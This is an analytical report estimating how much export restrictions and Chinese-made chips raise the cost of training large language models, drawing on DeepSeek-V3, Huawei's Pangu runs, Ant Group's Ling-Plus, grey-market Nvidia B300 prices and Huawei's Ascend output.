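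| A100 (IFP's speed) | 7.2 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| A100 (312 trillion FLOP/s per chip) | 14.4 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| H20 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| V100 | 36 | 3.3 | 36 | 8.3 | 10 |

The A100 has two rows because IFP's input looks wrong. IFP assumes an eight-chip A100 server runs at 5 petaFLOP/s, but eight chips at 312 trillion FLOP/s each supply only 2.5 petaFLOP/s. The higher number appears to be Nvidia's rating for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros, and IFP doesn't use sparse ratings for the newer chips. At the lower speed, the A100's penalty is about 6 instead of 3.

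IFP did not publish a cluster estimate for the H20, so the row here uses its figures of about $150,000 and 4.2 kilowatts for an H20 server and $530,000 for a B300 server. An H20 card cost about $11,500, a third or a quarter of the price of an H100, but it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Buyers were paying largely for its memory, so it is good value for some inference work but poor value for training. The penalties for the three slowest chips depend heavily on the networking assumption. If networking costs followed total speed, the penalties for the H20, the V100 and the corrected A100 would all fall to between 3.4 and 3.7.

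The V100's penalty of 10 is similar to an older estimate, but for a different reason. *AI Chips* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that using older AI chips would raise overall costs at least tenfold. It attributed this to their larger, more power-hungry transistors, whose electricity costs would "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". In the cluster calculation, energy accounts for less than a tenth of the V100's penalty.

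Electricity is too small a part of the bill to change the penalty much. At the H100's rated 700 watts per chip, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have used about 2 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $200,000 before cooling, or 3.5% of the run's $5.6 million rental cost. Chinese chips use more energy for the same work. Blablová and Rahman list peak 16-bit efficiencies of about 2.3 trillion FLOP per joule for the B200, 1.4 for the H100, 1.1 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 0.9 for the 910B. IFP estimates that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's large 910C system. If energy is 10% of the B300 cluster's cost, using 2.5 times as much adds only 15 percentage points to the penalty.

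The number format could matter more, because Blackwell chips like the B300 can calculate at 4 bits and Hopper chips like the H200 can't. A B300 server does 108 petaFLOP/s at FP4, three times its 8-bit speed. If developers could train entirely at FP4, the H200's penalty would triple to about 4.4. If half the arithmetic ran at FP4, the B300 cluster would finish the run 1.5 times as fast as at 8 bits, and the penalty would be about 2.2.

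In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained at 4-bit precision (FP4). OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used some 4-bit numbers but mixed them with more precise ones, so the computation could not run on the faster 4-bit circuits. Nvidia's researchers had trained a model at 4 bits without a large loss of quality, but it had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that did not support 4-bit training. The estimate of 1.45 therefore describes training practice at the end of 2025 and is too low for any developer that has since learned to train at FP4.

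### Why Huawei's list prices mislead

Huawei's chips look surprisingly cheap in Blablová and Rahman's comparison. The 910B and the H100 both supply 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision, and the 910C supplies 29 billion. On these figures, the 910C would have a penalty below 1 against the H100.

The result depends on the H100 price used. Blablová and Rahman used an original retail price of $44,000. At the $34,000 that Epoch AI gives elsewhere, the H100 matches the 910C at 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar. IFP puts the H200 about 16% ahead of the 910C. The cost penalty is measured against the best unrestricted hardware, which is now the B200 rather than the H100. The B200 supplies 64 billion FLOP/s per dollar, so on chip prices alone the penalty is a factor of 2.2 for the 910C and 2.9 for the 910B.

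IFP's cluster method gives a similar answer. Matching one B300 at 16 bits takes about 3.3 Huawei 910Cs, at an implied $26,000 each. With IFP's B300 price and energy figure, the penalty is about 2.0, which happens to match the source's doubling. This assumes equal utilisation, but Blablová and Rahman note that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically had poor utilisation. If the Nvidia cluster reached 33% utilisation and the Huawei cluster 25%, the penalty would be 2.7.

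List prices may also be lower than what the chips cost to make. A factory pays to process every chip on a silicon wafer, including the defective ones. The yield is the share that work. IFP reports estimates of 5 to 20% for Ascend chips and 60 to 80% for Blackwell. At a 12.5% yield, a factory has to process eight chips for each one it can sell, compared with fewer than two at 60%. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields of less than 50% at SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, against 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. They think such low yields make the chips dependent on state support.

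Low yields don't necessarily raise a developer's bill, because subsidies can keep chip prices down. But low yields make list prices a poor guide to what a much larger number of chips would cost. The earlier Ascend prices are an especially poor guide because, according to IFP, every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained processor silicon from TSMC.

### Ant Group's cheaper training run

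In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, describes training Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware. The model has 290 billion parameters and uses 28.8 billion of them for each token. The team estimated that training on each trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on its high-performance chip and 5.08 million yuan, or 20% less, on a lower-specification system.

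The team does not name the chips, but some are easy to guess from their specifications. Device D, the fast one, does 989 trillion FLOP/s, like an H100 or H800, and costs 27.5 yuan an hour. Device A does 370 trillion for 7 yuan and closely resembles the Ascend 910B. Device E does 147 trillion for 5.64 yuan and resembles the H20. Per unit of peak speed, device A costs about a third less than device D, and the other three devices cost 15 to 38% more. The saving therefore probably depended on device A, unless the slower chips achieved much better utilisation than device D.

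The cost formula allows a rough check of these figures. Training on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 28.8 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.7 × 10²³, FLOP. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours on device D, which implies a utilisation of 21%. If the cheaper system consisted only of device A, 5.08 million yuan would buy 726,000 hours, which implies a utilisation of 18%. Both are low but believable. At the team's rates, the full 9 trillion tokens would cost about $8 million on device D and $6 million on the cheaper system, so the job was nearly the size the industry source had in mind.

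Ant's result shows that a Chinese developer could save money by not using the best chip it could get, but the comparison uses Chinese prices. Device D cost 27.5 yuan an hour, or about $3.80, nearly twice the $2 in the estimate for DeepSeek's H800s. At $2, the run on device D would have cost about 3.3 million yuan per trillion tokens, and the cheaper system's penalty would have been 1.5. Device D also supports FP8, unlike device A. A developer that can train at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did, might get up to twice the speed from device D, and a doubling would more than cancel the saving.

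The team also describes expenses that a price per chip-hour leaves out. Some software operations were missing on one kind of chip or gave inconsistent results on another, and small precision errors built up over a long training run. The 20% saving covers only computing costs, not the engineers' time needed to fix such problems.

### What chips cost in China in 2026

Scarcity has pushed Chinese prices for Nvidia hardware far above list prices. In late 2025, a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China, only slightly more than the American price of about $500,000. By April 2026, it cost 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The report's sources blamed a crackdown on smuggling, the main way these banned servers reach China. Thubron's *Nvidia's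 banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites a later Financial Times report that put the price above 8 million yuan. The price of an Nvidia workstation card popular with AI startups also rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

Chinese prices for Nvidia B300 servers rose most steeply in the autumn. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the American price. A Shenzhen trader quoted in The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the Washington Post investigation behind that report, said the same server had cost $2 million two months earlier.

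The markup is less certain than the Chinese price because estimates of the American price differ. The Washington Post's comparison uses an estimate by Kyle Chan of Brookings that a similar American server costs $500,000 to $600,000. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), the South China Morning Post also found a Chinese price of about $3 million but cited American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times the American one.

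For a Chinese developer buying B300s, the speed ratio is 1, so the whole penalty comes from price. If servers are 71% of a cluster's cost and the other costs stay at American levels, a markup of 2.5 gives a penalty of about 2.1, and a markup of 6 gives about 4.6. The penalty would have been about 1.1 in late 2025, so on the highest estimate it quadrupled within a year without any change in the hardware. The B300 is the fastest chip in the world, but it can cost a Chinese developer more per computation than a slower one. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted servers, so the buyer bears the cost of breakdowns.

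Renting was once a way around the markup. In April, a one-year server rental in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $37 an hour. IFP's median American rent four months earlier was $41, although that median may include short rentals, which usually cost more. Renting has since become harder. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that B300 rents in China rose almost 10% in the weeks after 16 November, when Washington restricted remote access to chips in other countries. American rents fell about 7% from October.

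All these purchase prices are for single servers. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would need 256 servers, which would cost about $770 million at $3 million each. A buyer probably could not get that many at the quoted price, since one Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" and offered H200s, H100s and A100s instead.

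## Whether many slower chips can do the work of fewer fast ones

A developer that has found slower chips at an acceptable price can run them longer or use more of them at once. The cost formula gives the same cost for both options because it counts only chip-hours. But a longer run gives competitors time to move ahead, and each chip usually does less work in a larger cluster.

### Running the same chips for longer

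Chips and training methods keep improving while a run is in progress. If the run is long enough, a developer that waited, bought newer chips and started later with better methods would overtake it. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derives the point at which this happens. Take a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, which starts its run L years before that deadline. The computation it gets is L multiplied by what its budget buys per year at the start date. An earlier start increases L but means older hardware. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the product is largest when

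L = 1 ÷ g

Epoch AI first applied this to hardware alone, with g at 0.281 a year, and got a longest useful run of about 3.55 years.

Training methods improve much faster than hardware, so including them in the calculation shortens the longest useful run. Epoch AI more recently estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. These rates give a g of about 1.4 and a longest useful run of 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Leading developers have been approaching that limit. Among 38 large models released after 2020, training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take two years.

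A developer with a short training run can use much slower chips and still finish within the 8.6-month limit. DeepSeek-V3's run took about eight weeks, so the company could have used the same number of chips at a quarter of the speed. Chips at half speed would have delayed it by about eight weeks, which is a modest disadvantage. At Epoch AI's rates, the same money spent eight weeks later buys about 24% more effective computation. A run that already takes five months would exceed the limit on half-speed chips, so its developer would need more of them.

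Export limits may raise the maximum a little, because a developer that can't buy better chips gains less by waiting. If only its methods improved, the formula would give a maximum of about eleven months. That would help offset a penalty of 2, but not much of the H20's penalty of about 6.

### Dividing one run among more chips

Engineers can divide a training run among chips in four ways, and large runs combine them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate how much data moves between chips under each method.

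In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of each batch and then combine their adjustments. Each copy has to receive nearly two numbers per parameter for every batch, or about 2.7 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits.

Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across chips. Each chip holds part of a layer and produces partial sums, which the chips must add together before the next layer can begin. They do this for every layer and every token, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

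Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers, like stations on an assembly line. A chip passes on only a few thousand numbers per token, but chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. To keep them busy, software cuts the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and feeds them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

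Expert parallelism suits models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. These models contain many alternative blocks, called experts, which this method places on different chips. Software sends each token to the chips holding the experts it needs and then collects the results. This creates heavy traffic between chips, and a chip with a heavily used expert holds up all the others.

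### Why twice the chips give less than twice the speed

Data and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch, and there is a limit to how finely it can be divided. Huawei trained a 135-billion-parameter model, described in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), on 8,192 Ascend chips running 128 copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline stages. A batch of 2,048 text sequences gave each copy 16 microbatches, so the chips would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. Doubling the number of chips by running 256 copies on the same batch would have made training only about 1.5 times as fast, because each copy would have had eight microbatches and its chips would have been idle 47% of the time.

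Huawei's engineers reduced the idle share from 30% to 6.8% by giving each chip six separate groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes down the line six times. This requires the chips to send more messages. With the same method, doubling the number of chips would raise the idle share to about 13%, and the cluster would run 1.9 times as fast.

The obvious remedy is a larger batch, but that stops working too. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to adjust the parameters, until the estimate is already good enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula in which the progress from one batch is

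maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each batch achieves half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, which is a third more progress but requires twice the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the critical size grows as models improve, but perhaps only with the sixth root of training compute. On that estimate, a run with ten times the compute could use batches only about 1.5 times as large.

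Communication delay also limits how well many slower chips can replace fewer fast ones. Even a tiny message takes a few millionths of a second to reach another chip, and a model has to process its layers and batches in order. When more chips share a layer, each has less arithmetic to do but waits just as long for messages. Each chip also works on smaller pieces of a matrix, so it spends more of its time fetching numbers from its own memory.

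Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects for three-month runs on clusters of H100s. With ordinary networks, utilisation began to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers raised that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and at around 10³¹ FLOP delay made a three-month run impossible however much was spent. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less than the lowest of these figures. A three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy roughly 3 million H100s at 40% utilisation. The simulation is optimistic because it assumes, among other things, that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens, so real clusters probably reach these limits at smaller runs.

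Records of actual training runs don't yet show utilisation falling as runs grow. Epoch AI found utilisation estimates for 22 large models, and they rose slightly over time, by about 10% a year. The sample is small, but it suggests that engineers have so far improved their software at least as fast as larger clusters have made the work harder.

A cluster of slower chips reaches these limits at a smaller training run, because it needs more chips for the same computation. But a slower chip needs less data each second to run at full speed. The H20 has 6.1 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth for every trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 0.9 for the H100, 0.7 for the Ascend 910C and 0.4 for the H800. An H20 cluster should therefore lose relatively little time to data transfer over those links, and its main difficulty is needing nearly seven times as many chips as an H100 cluster.

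A larger cluster also breaks down more often. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers about their hardware, notes that the chance of a single failure rises in proportion to the size of the system. One failed chip can stop the whole run, which then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip caused a stop once in ten years, a cluster of 2,048 H100s would stop every 43 hours, and the 13,700 H20s needed to match its peak speed would stop every six and a half. If each restart wasted half an hour, the share of time lost would rise from about 1% to 8%. Zhao and colleagues worry more about errors that the hardware doesn't detect, because these can damage a model over a long run.

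The network also gets more expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network with two layers of switches can connect up to 16,384 chips for about $4,400 per chip, while a three-layer network for 65,536 chips costs $7,500 per chip. Two layers would be enough for 10,000 B300s, but the 22,500 H200s needed to match them would require three, adding about $70 million to the cost of the H200 cluster. At IFP's price of $530,000 for an eight-chip server, the B300 cluster would cost about $930 million in total, so IFP's penalty would rise only from 1.45 to about 1.53.

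### What the H800's slower links cost

The H800 makes it possible to isolate the effect of slow links, since Nvidia cut its interconnect bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and left its speed at AI arithmetic alone. Suppose that on an H100 a fraction f of each training step is communication between chips that doesn't overlap with arithmetic. On an H800 this part takes 2.25 times as long, so a step that took 1 unit of time now takes

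(1 − f) + 2.25f = 1 + 1.25f

Rao's estimate of a 10 to 30% slowdown corresponds to an f of 8 to 24%. For the links alone to double the cost, as the industry source's example implies, f would have to be 80%. The H100 cluster would then wait for data four-fifths of the time, so its owner would have a strong reason to rewrite the software before buying more chips.

The formula can understate the slowdown because it leaves out communication that overlaps with arithmetic on the H100. If a step has 0.8 seconds of arithmetic and 0.4 seconds of simultaneous communication, the communication adds no time on an H100. On an H800 the communication takes 0.9 seconds, so the step takes an eighth longer even though f was zero. The formula can also overstate the slowdown because it counts all traffic as using the slowed links, which connect the eight chips inside a server. Traffic between servers uses a separate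 network, and DeepSeek gave each H800 its own 50-gigabyte-per-second connection to it.

### How DeepSeek hid the communication

DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training to rely little on the slow links. They avoided tensor parallelism entirely, according to Zhao and colleagues, because it was inefficient on the H800. Instead they split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. This moved much of the traffic onto the network between servers, where it took about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers therefore ran communication and arithmetic at the same time. Running them in turn would have left the chips computing only half the time and nearly doubled the cost of the run.

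The company's solution, described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), was scheduling software called DualPipe. It feeds microbatches into both ends of the pipeline and pairs them so that a chip works on one while the network carries data for the other. The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, which could be in eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited the choice to experts in at most four. A token then crosses the slower network no more than four times, and faster links inside each server carry it to the right chips.

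Up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip, or about 15%, managed this traffic instead of training the model. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds on the 2,048 chips, with about 2.1 seconds of pipeline idling. The chips ran at 39% or 44% of their 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts the arithmetic for relating tokens to one another. The simpler estimate of a third leaves out some of that arithmetic and includes the chip-hours of later training stages.

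Of the $5.576 million total, $5.328 million went to the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training, which tunes the finished model's answers, cost only $10,000. The total excludes salaries, and DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Before the main run, for example, the engineers tested 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Such tests and engineering probably made up much of the real cost of working around the H800, but the published total leaves them out.

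DeepSeek never trained the same model on H100s, so no one can measure the penalty directly. But its results fit Rao's estimate much better than a doubling. Even if all 20 of the blocks that handled traffic were needed only because of the H800's slow links, which is unlikely, using them for arithmetic instead would have sped it up by less than a fifth.

The links between chips did little to limit the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

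### Training on Huawei's chips

The best-documented large training runs on Chinese chips are those of Huawei's own models. The 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei reports a utilisation of about 43% after balancing the pipeline and 52% after further tuning. Huawei describes this as a 9% relative improvement, but a rise from 43% to 52% is a relative gain of about 21%. Much of the tuning consisted of splitting calculations and messages into small pieces so that a chip could send one result while computing the next.

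These chips ran at 52% utilisation, higher than DeepSeek's H800s. The paper doesn't give their model number, but their 64 gigabytes of memory suggest the Ascend 910B. If so, the run took about eleven weeks, and roughly 4,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done it in the same time, so about two of these chips could replace one H100 for training this model.

Pangu Ultra was an easy case because it uses all its parameters for every token and has no experts to exchange tokens between. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a harder case, a 718-billion-parameter model with the same kind of expert design as DeepSeek-V3. The engineers initially got 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 Ascend chips. They later reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips and processed 2.4 times as many tokens per second. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5, and better software accounts for the remaining factor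 of 1.6.

Huawei designed the model to suit the chip before training it. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B and picked one with unusually wide layers, because the chip's arithmetic is fast relative to its links and memory. In training, they changed how tokens reach their experts so that most of the exchange happens within servers rather than between them. They also overlapped communication with arithmetic, much as DeepSeek had done, and cut the pipeline's idle time from 19% to 10.5%.

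According to published figures, Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip, and DeepSeek's processed 273 billion a day, or about 1,540 a second per chip. The two models are close in size and design, so one H800 did the work of about six Ascend chips. The H800's peak speed is 2.6 times the 910B's at 16 bits, and up to 5.3 times if the H800 calculates at 8 bits, which the 910B doesn't support. Lower utilisation of the Ascend chips and differences between the models explain the rest of the gap.

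Using six times as many chips does not necessarily cost six times as much. Ant Group's team paid 7 yuan an hour for a chip resembling the 910B and 27.5 yuan for one resembling the H800. At those prices, training on the slower chips would cost about 1.6 times as much. If the H800 cost $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, the ratio would be about 3.1. Both estimates depend on utilisation figures from Huawei, which sells the chips and had its own engineers tuning the software.

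Other developers have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to do so. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Industry insiders told the paper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links and weaker software.

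The cost formula does not account for failed runs. Extra money can pay for engineers, spare chips and restarts, but DeepSeek had some of the best training engineers in China and the manufacturer's help, and reportedly still gave up. Ant Group had milder problems of this kind, with missing operations and small numerical errors. Huawei's success with Pangu shows that these problems can be solved, at least by a company that knows its own chips and can design the model to fit them.

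Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 addresses the weakness in the links by connecting 384 Ascend 910Cs with a network meant to let them exchange data as if they were in one large server. At 752 trillion FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 289 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia's equivalent system connects 72 Blackwell chips and reaches 180 petaFLOP/s. Huawei therefore gets 1.6 times the peak arithmetic from 5.3 times as many chips, using about four times the electricity by IFP's efficiency estimate. On paper, this supports Huang's argument. But Huawei's own account, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), is about running finished models, so it doesn't settle how well the system trains them.

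Most of the claims made for Chinese chips in 2026 have the same gap. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of the training but didn't say which part, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that in June the Shenzhen government announced that about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had handled the model's post-training. The Huawei-led team adjusted every parameter, which does test the chips' memory and links. But post-training took only 0.2% of the chip-hours for V3, and even if the share has grown since, it is a much smaller job than the main run.

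Press accounts in early 2026 also said that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. A finished model would show that such a run is possible, but no one can work out the cost penalty without the number of chip-hours. Zhipu has been more specific about inference, telling the Global Times that more than 100,000 Chinese chips serve its GLM-5.3-Flash model at a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips (*Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*). Inference is easier to divide up than training because small groups of chips can answer separate requests without exchanging data, and if one group fails, the others keep working.

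DeepSeek's V5 should be a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, reported in November that the company planned to train the model on Ascend hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and describes it as the core hardware for the full training run. The Russian report *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) says V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model whose main training ran on Huawei's chips from the start.

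The Ascend 950 removes several of the handicaps that Huawei's engineers had to work around. The training version supports 8-bit arithmetic and has 144 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the chips that trained Pangu Ultra. Its links carry 2 gigabytes per second for every trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, about four times the H100's ratio and ten times the H800's. If DeepSeek still struggles, slow links are unlikely to be the reason, and stability or software problems are more likely. The chip has less than a quarter of the B300's 8-bit speed, so DeepSeek will need several times as many chips as an American developer would. How many Huawei can make is a separate problem.

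### A limit that more spending could hardly offset

DeepSeek could work around the H800's slower links because they were still almost half as fast as the H100's. A much stricter limit would be harder to work around. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses one that would let chips run finished models but not take part in large training runs. Inspectors might let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a very slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart propose this for checking compliance with a treaty, not as an export rule, and it would require physical access to data centres.

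DeepSeek-V3's training run shows roughly how slow the connection would have to be. Suppose its 2,048 chips formed 16 such groups, each with one copy of the model. Each group would have to receive about 2.5 terabytes from the others after every batch. To make each step take 100 times as long, the inspectors would have to limit each group to about 1.3 gigabytes per second, one five-thousandth of what its network connections could otherwise carry. The eight-week run would then take more than 15 years.

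The same connection would be ample for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives an average output of 1,850 tokens per second for each of DeepSeek's H800s. At that rate, with four bytes per token, all 128 chips together would send less than a megabyte per second.

Buying more groups would hardly shorten the run, because every group would still have to exchange 2.5 terabytes after each batch. Larger batches would reduce the number of exchanges, but only up to the critical batch size. Giving each group different layers instead of a full copy of the model wouldn't help much either, because the groups would have to pass on about 1.8 terabytes of intermediate results per batch.

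Better methods are a more serious threat to such a limit, and Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties. If the groups could train separately for 100 batches before combining their adjustments, the slowdown would fall from a hundredfold to about twofold, provided the model still learned as well.

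## Whether enough chips can be obtained at any price

A developer that can make thousands of slower chips work together still has to obtain them. The industry source's estimate assumed that the extra chips were for sale, which was reasonable in May 2023, when Nvidia was selling the H800 to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Higher spending increases the total supply of chips if factories can expand, but if output is fixed, it changes only the price and who gets the chips. Suppose output is fixed at 750,000 chips a year and ten Chinese companies each spend $1.5 billion on them. The price settles at $20,000, and each company gets 75,000 chips. If one company doubles its budget, the price rises to $22,000. That company gets about 136,000 chips, and each of the others gets about 68,000. If all ten double their budgets, the price rises to $40,000 and each still gets 75,000.

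When supply is fixed, one company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but higher spending can't end the shortage for the whole industry. Even one company can't outbid its rivals when officials decide who gets the chips, as American and Chinese officials often did in 2025 and 2026. The Chinese trade in banned B300 servers already looks like a market with fixed supply, since the highest reported price more than tripled within months.

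Over several years, high prices can fund new factories, so the effect of spending depends on how much and how quickly each source of chips can grow.

### What Huawei can make

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Some accounts give Huawei's capacity as 750,000 chips, which Epoch AI treats as the planned output of a single model, the Ascend 950PR. It estimated the output of the other models from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's unit counts using the chips' peak speeds.

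| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's chips add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

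The table also shows why memory is the bottleneck. Chinese factories supply enough HBM for chips equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei makes the rest of its chips with foreign HBM, most of it stockpiled before the export ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though Chinese HBM production is growing quickly.

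Huawei's other solution was to build the 950PR around ordinary memory, which China can make in quantity, but the chip has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C as a result. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, because prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei intends the 950DT, which has faster memory, for training. Epoch AI estimates that there will be only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026 and that most will have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the announced 144.

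More money could buy more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at least over a few years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese plants expand. But it calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced for it in 2028, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because by then the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei more than the supply of memory.

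Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, cited an estimate of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2025 in a letter covered by Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Epoch AI's figure for all Ascends that year is four times as high, largely because Huawei had more foreign parts than people realised. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate could also be too low if Huawei has another hidden stockpile, but the gap with Nvidia is so wide that a moderate error would hardly matter. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If it made that many instead of the 430,000 Epoch AI estimates, the extra output would equal about half a percent of Nvidia's.

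Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, up from the roughly 50% it expected in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more chips overall, because it can also rise when competitors leave. The same article puts the Chinese market at about 4 million accelerators in 2025, of which Nvidia and AMD supplied 2.36 million and Chinese companies 1.64 million. If the Chinese total grew by the 83% that TrendForce projects for high-end domestic chips, it would reach 3 million in 2026. At a 90% share, the whole market would then be about 3.3 million chips, down from 4 million the year before. This estimate is rough because the sources may count different chips, but it suggests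 that Chinese makers have not yet replaced what Nvidia and AMD stopped supplying.

### Licences from Washington and permission from Beijing

American chips could fill the gap if Washington and Beijing both allowed the sales, but since 2025 they have rarely both done so at the same time. Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. In August, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Moolenaar objected that this gave the government an incentive to approve exports that improve China's AI, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025).

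Buyers can cover a 15% fee by spending more, even if Nvidia passes all of it on to them, but Beijing's response was harder to overcome. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe, and the authorities barred state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July. The American ban covered most of that quarter, so Beijing's campaign can't be the only cause.

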